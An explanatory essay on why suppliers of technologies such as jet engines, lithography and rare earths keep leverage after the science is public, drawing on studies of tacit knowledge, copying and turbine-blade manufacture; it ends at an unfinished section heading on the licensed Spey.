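# Technologies where suppliers kept their leverage after the know-how spread

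## What supply-side leverage is, and why public knowledge does not always end it

Textbooks have explained for decades how a jet engine works. It compresses air, burns fuel in it, and lets the hot gas turn a turbine on its way out of the back. But very few firms can make a jet engine that an airline would buy. A government that falls out with those firms, or with their home countries, cannot learn to replace their engines from textbooks alone.

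Supply-side leverage is a supplier's power to obtain something from a buyer by offering supply, attaching conditions to it or refusing it. The supplier may obtain anything from a high price to a change in another country's foreign policy, and may be a company or a government that can tell the company what to do. Such leverage arises at a chokepoint, a stage of production that buyers cannot do without and that few suppliers can perform. Examples include making airliner engines, the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips, the most accurate machine tools, and certain chemicals that chip factories use, as well as separating rare-earth metals. The basic science behind all of these is old and public.

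A chokepoint requires more than a large market share. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three tests: one country or a group of close allies has a near monopoly, buyers can find no substitute in the short term, and a cut-off hurts the buyer far more than the seller. Medical masks fail the second test. In January 2020 the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and domestic makers met less than a tenth of demand. When China curbed exports to supply its own people, American shelves emptied. By the summer there were enough masks for state and local governments to require them, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95s, the close-fitting type. Fishman concludes that masks were never a chokepoint. This is a judgement of degree, since a few months without masks is serious in a pandemic, but a supplier who wants concessions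 needs the shortage to outlast the negotiation.

### Tacit knowledge and complementary assets

Know-how is the knowledge that makers need to get a thing to work, whether or not anyone has written it down. Part of it is tacit knowledge, the skill that people and organisations have but cannot fully write down, and that others learn by practice or contact. Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and may even hold a completely wrong theory of it. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use the list until they have practised at the bedside. A teacher helps, but every instruction leaves a gap that pupils have to close by their own effort, and in closing it they discover something the teacher was unable to tell them.

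Polanyi wrote about the skills of individuals, such as cycling. Later writers applied his idea to factories, a step that needs separate evidence from experiments and from the history of attempts to copy machines. Polanyi did not think that tacit knowledge must stay tacit. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which may help in training, though nobody acquires the skill by learning these acts separately. A rival with good instruments and enough patience can therefore write down part of what the leader's staff know only by habit, but how much varies by process.

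Besides skill, a newcomer lacks complementary assets, which are the things a maker needs in addition to the core invention, such as suppliers, plant, test data, service networks and customers. The economist David Teece (1986) argues in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* that when rivals can easily copy an invention, the profits go to whoever holds the scarce complementary assets, often someone other than the inventor.

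*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the same paper, illustrates the point with the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI developed it and brought it to the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than ordinary hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing. EMI was not set up to provide either and was slow to see the need. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features, and two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already had service organisations and a reputation with hospitals. General Electric began taking orders in 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost first place in the market. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979, the same year that the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI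 to accept a rescue by another company.

Some complements give their owners little leverage. A running-shoe factory uses mostly general-purpose equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles, so an inventor of a better shoe can find another factory. Specialised assets give their owners more leverage. They lose their value if the product they serve fails, so few firms will risk the money to build them, and the existing owners face little competition. In the extreme case, where one firm has an airtight monopoly over such an asset and the invention is easy to copy, Teece reckons that all the profit could go to that firm. Teece is writing about profit rather than coercion, but a firm that can set its own price because buyers have no alternative can also refuse to sell.

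### Principle, design and production

When people say that a technology "has spread", they may mean its principle, its design or the ability to produce it. The principle explains why the technology works. The design specifies its parts, shapes and materials. The ability to produce it means being able to make it at the required quality and volume, at a cost that buyers will accept.

A technology's principle, its design and the ability to produce it spread at different speeds because people acquire them in different ways. They learn the principle from journals and lectures. Any customer can learn much of the design by taking the product apart and measuring it. The ability to produce it spreads through experienced people, equipment and long trial and error, and the product itself may reveal little about how it was made. Teece notes that patents protect manufacturing processes especially poorly,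 but that a firm can rely on trade secrets instead if it can sell the product without revealing the process.

A plant owner can know what a petrochemical catalyst is without knowing how to make it. The owner can analyse a purchased catalyst, even if the licence forbids it. But the catalyst's most important properties depend on its fine physical structure, and, as Teece points out, analysing that structure does not reveal the process that creates it. General Electric had no such difficulty with the scanner once it had worked out the design, because it already knew how to build and service complicated medical machines.

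A producer has to achieve quality, then volume, then a competitive cost. A laboratory that makes one good part has shown quality without volume, and a state factory that makes thousands at five times the leader's cost has both but could not survive in an open market. Buyers differ in which shortcomings they can accept. An air force may accept an engine that burns more fuel and needs overhaul more often, but an airline with competitors cannot. A product that is worse than the leader's but adequate for the buyer's purpose is a good-enough substitute, and it can end a supplier's leverage over some customers years before anyone matches the leader.

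In many technologies, including scanners, the spread of know-how ended the first supplier's control. The cases where a few suppliers kept control long after the science became public are exceptions that need explaining.

### Refusing supply and attaching conditions to it

The catalyst licence also shows how a supplier can have leverage without refusing to supply anyone. The licensee accepts the licensor's terms and depends on the licensor for catalyst for as long as the plant runs. A licensee who breaks the terms risks losing the supply and perhaps having to close the plant. Usually the supplier gets paid, the plant operates, and the supplier has no need to cut off the catalyst.

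A supplier may instead refuse outright to sell, in order to keep a rival weak. It loses revenue from the first day and gives the buyer a strong reason to look elsewhere, but the buyer goes without. Fishman argues that governments often fail to decide whether they want to deter a rival or weaken it, although the two aims call for opposite policies. To deter an invasion of Taiwan, the United States would do best to let China grow more dependent on American technology and keep the option of cutting it off. To make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut off the technology now. Fishman thinks gradual tightening serves neither aim well, because the target starts adapting at the first restriction.

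Conditional supply looks like the more durable kind of leverage, since a well-supplied buyer has little commercial reason to pay for a second source. That holds only while buyers trust the supply to continue, and their trust depends partly on how other buyers are treated. In 2015, the year after the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia, China launched its own system for clearing renminbi payments, though it had not been the target. The system now has about 1,700 participating institutions. Fishman describes it as an insurance policy that China could scale up in a crisis, not as a serious challenge to the dollar.

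There is some statistical evidence that the threat alone has effects. The idea comes from a 1945 book by Albert Hirschman, whom the economist Barry Eichengreen credits with showing how a dominant state could shape its trade so that disruptions would hurt its partners. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, turned this into a measure. For each pair of countries, they compared how heavily each relied on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They then related the result to 19 million recorded diplomatic and political events between 2001 and 2021. When one country's power over the other rose by one standard deviation, dealings between the two increased the following year by 38.4 percent on average, or 18.8 percent at the median. The effect was larger for complex products and for goods that the American government lists as critical. "Dealings" here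 covers everything from proposals for a meeting to military threats, and Liu and Yang say that they cannot assess what came of them. The study therefore supports the claim that dependence leads countries to engage with each other, but it does not show which of them got what they wanted.

The best-known account of how governments come to control chokepoints they usually do not own is "weaponised interdependence". Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, observe that global economic networks grow lopsided because firms join the network that others have already joined, until most of the traffic runs through a few hubs. States with authority over a hub can then watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarises this as a bargaining advantage that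 an actor draws from its position in a network. The main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which some 11,000 financial institutions were sending payment instructions by 2016. To use such a position, a state also needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies through which to give it orders. The United States and its allies had both for financial messaging. Over the internet, Farrell and Newman argue, the United States could gather information but had no institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off. They also acknowledge that oil has too many sellers to offer a single point of control, and that states that fear exclusion build alternatives. The theory fits manufactured goods imperfectly, because banks stay with SWIFT since all the other banks use it, whereas an airline stays with its engine maker because hardly anyone else can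 make the engine. The point about jurisdiction still applies to these goods.

### Estimating the loss from a cut-off

To compare cases as different as a chemical and a jet engine, it helps to have a rough common measure of what a buyer stands to lose:

**loss from a cut-off ≈ loss per month × (months to substitute − months of stock)**

The loss per month is the value of everything the buyer can no longer do, which may be hundreds of times the price of the missing input. Time to substitute is how long a cut-off buyer needs to get an adequate replacement in the required volume. It includes qualification, the testing a customer or regulator requires before accepting a new part, material or supplier. If the buyer's stock lasts longer than the time to substitute, the loss is zero.

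Suppose an industry loses 2 billion dollars for every month it goes without a certain component. Developing a replacement would take 24 months, and the industry has 6 months of stock. If supply were cut off, it would lose 2 × (24 − 6) = 36 billion dollars. Each extra month of stock would reduce that loss by 2 billion dollars, as would developing the replacement a month faster, but adding stock is usually easier.

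Companies reason in a similar way about fires and floods. *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi et al.) describes a model for Ford that starts from the effect a disruption would have on the company's operations, without first estimating its probability. The formula above likewise measures how much harm would be done, but not how likely anyone is to do it.

The calculation is also too simple because replacements rarely arrive all at once. If a good-enough substitute met half the industry's needs from month 12, the loss would be 2 billion a month for six months and 1 billion a month for the next twelve, a total of 24 billion instead of 36 billion.

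Buyers can also retaliate. A country that depends on its rival for magnets may be the rival's only source of something else, so Liu and Yang measure the difference between the two countries' dependence on each other rather than the size of either. A supplier with an enormous hold over a buyer may have very little leverage if the buyer has an equal hold over it.

A supplier that cuts off a buyer also loses sales. For rare earths, this loss is tiny compared with the harm to the buyer. China earned about 3.4 billion dollars from exports of rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, according to Fishman, who compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one such element, neodymium, would cost the United States more than 600 billion dollars. That estimate is startlingly high, but even a tenth of it would far exceed China's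 export earnings. Sellers of expensive machines are in a weaker position, because the revenue they give up pays for the research that keeps them ahead. The lost sales also do not return once the buyer has its own source.

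## Tacit skill: why published designs are not enough to build from

How long a cut-off buyer needs to find a substitute depends partly on how much a newcomer can learn from documents. If a complete set of drawings were enough, a rival could buy or steal them and start production as soon as its factory was ready. Several researchers have tested this by following people who tried to build a technology from its documents. Most eventually succeeded, but they needed a lot of trial and error, and often help from someone who had done it before.

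### Copying a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the best-known study, concerns the TEA laser, a small carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge would normally collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory ran the first one in 1968, kept it classified for two years and announced it in early 1970. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain.

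Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had each learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins traced involved people going to work or study at the source laboratory. Many builders still failed after a first visit and had to go back or phone. One British group outside the sample built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser.

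Builders who visited another laboratory learned details that nobody had thought to write down. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. A builder working from the circuit diagram, which doesn't show where to put the capacitor, would naturally stand it on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) would prevent the laser from working. A builder who had seen another laboratory's laser would make a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

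Builders also needed to know which details did not matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One recipient found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckons that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

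Some of this knowledge was secret rather than tacit in Polanyi's sense. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always proved that it had built the device but never contained enough for anyone else to do so. Other knowledge could be passed on in a sentence once somebody had noticed it, such as the fact that a long lead ruins the laser. A later article did give scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it still began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins thought the field unusually well suited to his argument because it was new and experimental. But his footnotes also record that a French laboratory and a British government one built the more advanced version of the laser within six months of the Canadians, so good laboratories already working on the problem were hardly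 behind.

The delay was much longer in another case that Collins studied. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge. The significance of such knowledge is still disputed, and *A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on the same episode, calls it "moot".

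### What happens when practice stops

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that a skill that exists only in people can be lost when they die, even in nuclear weapons design, whose general principles have been public since 1945. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said they relied on judgement, for instance about when to trust their computer models, and that they had acquired it by working beside senior colleagues. A recruit with the right training in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become a full designer. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found he could not.

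Very few people had this judgement. One interviewee said the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, Linton Brooks, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, said that those still at work who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit into one bus. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in an "important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A later generation could make them again, but would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

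The designers had a reason to stress how indispensable they were, since some of them were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this in the version of the article reprinted in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, and look for independent evidence in past attempts to copy nuclear weapons. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent more than twenty people to work at the American laboratory at Los Alamos and still needed five years. Its scientists could describe the finished bomb clearly but often did not know how to make its parts.

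Missing skill cannot explain all of this delay, because both countries also had to build the industries that supplied the materials, and the Soviet Union had just come through a devastating war. Both countries also succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that later programmes have some advantages: their staff know from earlier programmes how hard the task is, can borrow skills from related industries, and may find a simpler route to a cruder result. A company trying to copy a commercial product has the same advantages.

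In a purer case of forgetting, the United States had to copy its own material. It produced a material codenamed Fogbank in the 1980s and later needed more to refurbish warheads. Gilli and Gilli (2019) recount in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that repeated attempts failed because few records survived and almost all the experienced staff had left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million. Better records would presumably have helped, so the difficulty reflected poor documentation as well as lost skill.

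### How complexity makes copying harder

Gilli and Gilli use Fogbank as a side example in arguing that China cannot easily copy American weapons. They also argue that copying has become harder over the past 150 years, despite the internet, global trade and cyber espionage.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part may interfere with others, for example by heating, shaking or corroding them. Among n parts there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 300 parts make 44,850 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Tolerances have also shrunk. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating reflect little radar back to its source, but three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch from the surface are enough to spoil the effect.

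To use someone else's design, a copier needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity: laboratories, test facilities, trained workers and experience from earlier projects. A century ago, an ordinary engineering firm already had most of this. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Radar test ranges and experience with stealth coatings have few civilian uses, so a country has to acquire them specifically for military work. According to Teece, specialised assets like these give their owners the most power.

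The knowledge has also moved from individuals to organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth combat aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. The celebrated aircraft designer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson believed the F-117 would never fly. He was right about its aerodynamics, but the aircraft flew because software adjusted the controls many times a second. That software drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of other people. No single defector could have explained the whole aircraft to a foreign government. Gilli and Gilli conclude that stolen blueprints are worth much less than they were in 1900.

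### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli test this on two rising powers. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship so much faster and better armed than its predecessors that it made them obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had obstructed research on turbines, which powered the new ship. Germany still copied the design within three to five years. By 1910–11, even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected about as well as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German ships hit their targets with 2.3 percent of their shells and British ships with 2.45 percent.

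China should have had an easier time because it had faster economic growth, far more foreign investment and a huge espionage effort. The United States brought the F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005. China's rival fighter, the J-20, appeared around 2011, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the F-22 about twenty years after the programme began. Their follow-up article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, listed weak engines, problems with the flight-control software and a less stealthy layout. Their account stops in 2018–19, so it doesn't show how the two countries compare today.

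The contrast between five years and twenty exaggerates the effect of complexity on copying, because development has slowed for inventors too. Gilli and Gilli themselves note that weapons that once took months to develop now take years or decades. Their argument depends on how long the copy takes relative to the original, which they do not calculate. Two cases also cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of other differences between imperial Germany and modern China.

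The political scientist Robert Farley wrote in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) that the argument might overturn what scholars believed about the spread of military technology. But he objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied that being second may be worth little when an aircraft has to hide from the best radars, because small flaws let the enemy detect it from further away. They also pointed out that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and Russia and China were able to examine an F-117 that the United States lost over Serbia in the 1990s. Yet in 2019 no other country had a bomber like the American B-2.

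This reply works well for fighter aircraft but less well for most industrial goods. No enemy searches a factory's chemicals for flaws, so the factory can keep working with the second-best supplier's product if it meets the specification. China's rise to second place in a field as hard as stealth suggests that a determined country can reach that position.

Even in war, a rival may not need to copy a weapon to counter it. The journalist Franz-Stefan Gady argued to Gilli and Gilli that China could threaten an aircraft carrier costing more than 13 billion dollars with missiles costing around a million each. Mauro Gilli answered that the United States can use the same tactic, and that China would hardly be building its own carriers and fighters if it thought missiles were enough. But China may want carriers for other purposes and still be able to keep American ones at a distance with missiles.

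Partial copying also helps. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2014 testimony *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* credits the improvement in Chinese weapons to foreign technology combined with better manufacturing at home. Mauro Gilli told Gady that his findings do not mean "that imitation is impossible", only that it has become much harder. The evidence from lasers, bombs and aircraft suggests that copying is slow and expensive, but not that a determined state can be shut out for good. Even so, a delay may be all the leader needs if it has a better product ready by the time the copy arrives.

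### Hiring, simulation and sensors

If the skill is in people, a rival can hire them, as Chinese lithography projects have done with former employees of the Dutch toolmaker ASML. Collins's results suggest this should help. Gilli and Gilli argue, however, that each engineer knows only a fraction of a modern system, and the British bomb project partly supports this. Even twenty people with first-hand experience left large gaps in the project's knowledge, because they had not worked in every part of the laboratory. Hiring a whole team would leave fewer gaps, but the team would still have to work with unfamiliar suppliers and equipment, and could not always tell in advance which of its habits depended on the previous ones.

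Simulation is another way around the problem, because it lets newcomers practise on a model, where mistakes do little harm. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its laboratories received some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* reports that these and new experiments helped to train another generation of weapons scientists. Senior managers still said that the weapons' reliability ultimately depended on expert judgement. In aviation, Gilli and Gilli describe how computer models of the F/A-18 fighter failed to predict one of its problems and were little help in solving it, so the manufacturer had to go back to ground and flight tests. They thought that artificial intelligence would have the same limits, but they were writing well before today's models.

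Sensors can replace some skill too. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a manufacturing step in which workers watched for a metal surface to turn shiny and then slightly hazy. Engineers had tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye. That was in the 1980s, and a modern camera with suitable software might well do better. But engineers have to know what to measure before sensors can help. One of the TEA lasers worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders thought insignificant, so they would have had no reason to record it.

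Turning skill into data also makes it easier to steal. Andrea Gilli conceded to Gady that 3D printing might help rivals reproduce some components, because it requires firms to write down the technical details and uses standard machines. A leader that digitises its production to reduce its dependence on veteran staff runs the same risk.

### Learning by doing and the experience curve

A newcomer that has a working product still pays more to make each unit. Workers get faster with practice, and engineers gradually find the causes of defects. Economists call this learning by doing. It can be slow. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate that shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 percent of their best productivity.

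The experience curve describes the effect on cost. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If the share is 20 percent and the first unit costs 100 dollars, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. In general:

**cost of unit n = cost of unit 1 × n^(log₂ 0.8) ≈ cost of unit 1 × n^(−0.32)**

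Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20 percent, and a leader has made 6,400 machines while a newcomer has made 100. The leader is six doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, of the newcomer's. If the leader's latest machine cost $1 million, the newcomer's latest would cost about $3.8 million.

The gap then narrows quickly if the newcomer can keep producing. If each firm makes another 1,500 machines, the newcomer will have doubled its output four times and cut its cost to about 1.6 million dollars. The leader will have less than doubled its output, and its cost will be about 930,000. If the newcomer sold every machine for 1 million dollars, it would lose a total of roughly 2.6 billion before its cost fell to that price. Few private investors would accept such a loss, but many governments could afford it.

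Real learning curves are less regular, because the rate differs between products and a major redesign can send even the leader back towards the start. A newcomer may also start partway down the curve if it can buy mature equipment or hire experienced staff. It will probably struggle most to find customers for thousands of machines that are at first worse and more expensive than the leader's. A government can order domestic firms to buy them. A foreign supplier's refusal to sell has much the same effect, because it leaves those firms with no other supplier.

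## Jet engines: turbine blades, certification and China's long effort to catch up

China has worked on jet engines for half a century, with the help of public money, captive customers, a foreign licence and stolen trade secrets. Its newest fighters now fly on Chinese engines, but its own airliner, the C919, still uses imported ones, which the United States briefly stopped selling to China in 2025. The C919 still depends on imports partly because of the turbine blade, a piece of metal about as long as a finger, and partly because airlines demand things of an engine that air forces do not.

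### Why hotter gas makes a better engine

The turbine in a jet engine drives the compressor. The remaining work propels the aircraft, through a fast exhaust in a fighter and mostly by turning the big front fan in an airliner. Compressing a kilogram of air takes the same work however hot the gas becomes afterwards, but hotter gas does more work as it expands, which leaves more for propulsion.

In a textbook calculation that ignores friction and other losses, raising the temperature of the gas entering the turbine by about a fifth, from 1,400 K to 1,700 K, increases the energy left over after compression by almost half. The engine takes in air at 288 K (15 °C) and uses about 475 kilojoules per kilogram to compress it to 30 times atmospheric pressure. The turbine recovers about 875 kilojoules per kilogram at 1,400 K, leaving 400, and about 1,060 at 1,700 K, leaving 585.

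A fighter designer uses the surplus to get more thrust from an engine of the same weight, while an airliner designer can use it to build a smaller core that drives a larger fan, which saves fuel. The efficiency of a lossless engine would depend only on its compression. Real compressors and turbines waste some of the work that passes through them, so high compression improves efficiency only when the gas is hot enough to make up for the loss.

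In the newest engines, gas reaches the first row of turbine blades at well over 1,800 K, but the nickel alloy in the blades starts to melt at roughly 1,600 K. Air cooling and a thin ceramic coating can together hold the metal at around 1,300 K. Some of the compressed air bypasses the flame and flows through winding passages inside each blade. At perhaps 900 K, this air is still cool enough to carry heat away. It then leaves through rows of tiny holes and spreads over the blade's surface as a film cooler than the gas. The ceramic coating slows the heat that gets through the film.

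Using air for cooling increases fuel consumption, because the engine compresses that air but gets less work out of it. Designers therefore use as little as they dare, which leaves a thin margin for error. In *Why Jet Engines Aren’t “Made In China”*, the blogger Japi (2026) says that the outward pull on a spinning blade exceeds the weight of a Ford Focus and that airlines expect the blade to last 30,000 flying hours.

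### Making a blade

Production starts with the alloy. According to Japi, Frank Whittle's first jet engines used a nickel alloy that stretched under load above 700 °C and lasted only tens of hours. Metallurgists made it much stronger by adding more titanium and some aluminium, which form tiny particles in the nickel that obstruct its deformation. Later alloys added rhenium, whose world production is about fifty tonnes a year. Doubling the rhenium let the blades run hotter but made them brittle, so the most recent alloys also contain ruthenium. In China Daily's *China pushes superalloy R&D for aircraft engines* (2026), Li Jiarong, a researcher at the Chinese state engine maker's materials institute, said that strength at high temperature must be balanced against density, cost, ease of casting and compatibility with the coating. A chemical test of the melt reveals wrong proportions the same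 day, but a few parts per million of sulphur may go unnoticed until the coating flakes off in service.

The foundry next makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling passages. Workers inject wax around the core to form a model of the blade, coat the wax with layers of ceramic, and melt the wax out, leaving a hollow mould with the core suspended inside. The core is thin and brittle, and molten metal at about 1,500 °C can crack or shift it. Workers discover a broken core when they dissolve the ceramic out of the finished casting. A core that has moved by a tenth of a millimetre leaves one wall of the blade too thin. If nobody measures that wall, the fault first appears as a hot spot in a running engine.

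The foundry then casts the blade as a single crystal, because metal normally freezes as many separate crystals and a hot blade tends to crack along the boundaries between them. A furnace slowly lowers the filled mould out of its hot zone so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. Several crystals start growing at the base, but a corkscrew-shaped channel lets only one through, and that one fills the mould. Japi writes that dozens of variables have to stay within very small tolerances, and that a disturbance or a trace of dissolved gas can start stray crystals. Acid etching reveals most stray crystals soon after casting, and X-rays show whether the main crystal points in the right direction.

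By Japi's figures, established makers get 50 to 70 percent usable blades from this step, while a newcomer would stay in the "low tens" for years. Japi gives no source for these figures. A set of 70 blades takes about 117 castings at a yield of 60 percent and 467 at 15 percent. The scrap metal is a smaller problem for the newcomer than working out which of the dozens of variables spoiled each blade. The newcomer learns whether a correction worked only after casting and inspecting another batch.

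A laser or an electric spark then drills the cooling holes, often hundreds of them, each about half a millimetre wide. The drill can hit the opposite wall or leave a thin layer of remelted metal with microscopic cracks. Blowing air through the blade reveals a blocked hole immediately, but the cracks may grow only after thousands of take-offs.

For the thermal coating, the manufacturer applies a metal layer that bonds to the blade and then condenses ceramic vapour on top. If the surface is contaminated, the coating can look perfect but come off hundreds of hours later, and the bare patch then overheats. Coating can also narrow the holes drilled in the previous step, which is one reason a factory cannot perfect each step separately.

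Inspectors finally check the blades with X-rays, penetrating dyes and airflow tests. These tests find flaws that inspectors know to look for and that the instruments can resolve. To decide which flaws are harmless, inspectors need records of blades that have come back from years in service. A newcomer without such records must either scrap good blades or ship some bad ones. The laser builders Collins studied also could not tell at first which details mattered, but they found out in days rather than years.

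Japi counts seven companies that can make turbine blades at scale, all American or British, and about a hundred firms in fifteen countries whose products go into a single blade. Four companies build the casting furnaces. The count of seven can hardly be worldwide, because China casts single-crystal blades for its own engines. Still, these figures show what a country would have to reproduce if it lost access to the Western supply chain.

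### What twenty degrees can do

Hot metal under a steady load stretches slowly, even when the load is much too small to break it at once. Engineers call this creep. To estimate how long a part will last, they often use a relation that F. R. Larson and James Miller published in 1952:

**T × (20 + log₁₀ t) = constant**

Here T is the metal's temperature in kelvin and t is the time to failure in hours. The constant depends on the alloy and the load.

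Suppose a part lasts 1,000 hours at 1,300 K. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, so the constant is 1,300 × (20 + 3) = 29,900. If the metal runs at 1,320 K instead, 20 plus the logarithm of the life must equal 29,900 ÷ 1,320, or 22.65. The logarithm of the life is then 2.65, so the part lasts about 450 hours, and a temperature error of 1.5 percent has cut its life by more than half. These numbers are illustrative, but real alloys behave in much the same way.

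A slightly thin wall, a slightly narrow hole or a bare patch in the coating can each heat the metal beneath by 20 K. Two such errors in the same place would cut the part's life to about 205 hours. A foundry's blades may therefore match the drawing almost everywhere, pass inspection and run well on the test stand, and the engine may still wear out far too soon. A manufacturer that gets slightly ahead also benefits, since a part that runs 20 K cooler than planned lasts about 2,290 hours.

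*Powering Proliferation*, a study by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the life of Chinese jet engines at no more than a quarter of that of Western ones. In the example above, running 35 K hotter would be enough to produce that ratio. Engines wear out for other reasons too, so heat may not explain the Chinese engines' shorter lives, but the example suggests that a fourfold gap in life need not reflect a huge gap in engineering. The study dates from when China's most advanced fighter engine had only just started flying, and the ratio may have improved since.

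### Certification, fleet records and servicing

An air force can decide for itself that an engine is good enough, but an airline needs the approval of a regulator, which tests a new engine at high altitude, in icing conditions and while it takes in water and birds. According to 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, putting a new engine on an already approved airliner counts as a major design change under rules that China shares with other countries. The manufacturer has to recheck the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and the engine's compatibility with the flight controls. Regulators also examine whether the factory can make every engine to the same standard as the ones they tested.

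Approval in one country does not guarantee approval in another. Pilots from the European Union's aviation regulator began flying the C919 in January 2026. By July they had found "no major hardware risks" (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*), but no certification date was in sight. The aircraft they were testing had Western engines, and a Chinese engine would need its own European assessment.

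Airlines also want evidence from service. GE Aerospace, the American engine maker, can tell customers that the fleet of C909s, a smaller Chinese jet with GE engines, has flown more than 2 million hours, with 99.97 percent of flights over the past year departing as planned. A newcomer cannot buy such a record and can do little to build one faster. If an engine type runs for N hours without a failure, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less often than about 3 times in N hours. To show that failures are rarer than one in 500,000 hours, the maker therefore needs 1.5 million hours without a failure. Comac, the state company that builds the C919, had delivered 37 of the jets by July 2026. If all 37 had two Chinese engines, each running 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need nearly seven years to reach 1.5 million hours.

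Airlines also need somebody to repair an engine wherever it breaks down. GE's service network in China took decades to build. GE Aerospace lists a training centre in Sichuan from 1996, a team that repairs engines without removing them from the aircraft from 1998, and a round-the-clock support centre in Shanghai from 2006. GE Aerospace also announced that a Chengdu workshop had become the first in China licensed to overhaul the LEAP-1C, the C919's engine. Air China set up the workshop with CFM, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran.

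Engine makers earn much of their profit from servicing. They commonly sell new engines at a steep discount and earn the money back over twenty or thirty years of overhauls and spare parts. A newcomer has to match the discounted price without the income from an older fleet. Its established rivals also inspect their own worn engines at every overhaul and use what they learn in the next design. The older fleet and the servicing business are specialised complementary assets in Teece's sense, and they keep the airline dependent on the supplier long after the sale. In November 2026 China Eastern, a big state-owned airline, chose CFM engines for 101 new Airbus jets and ordered spare engines and long-term servicing with them, according to Comoglio (2026), in *China Eastern Picks CFM LEAP-1A Engines for 101 A320neo Family Jets*.

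### The licensed Spey

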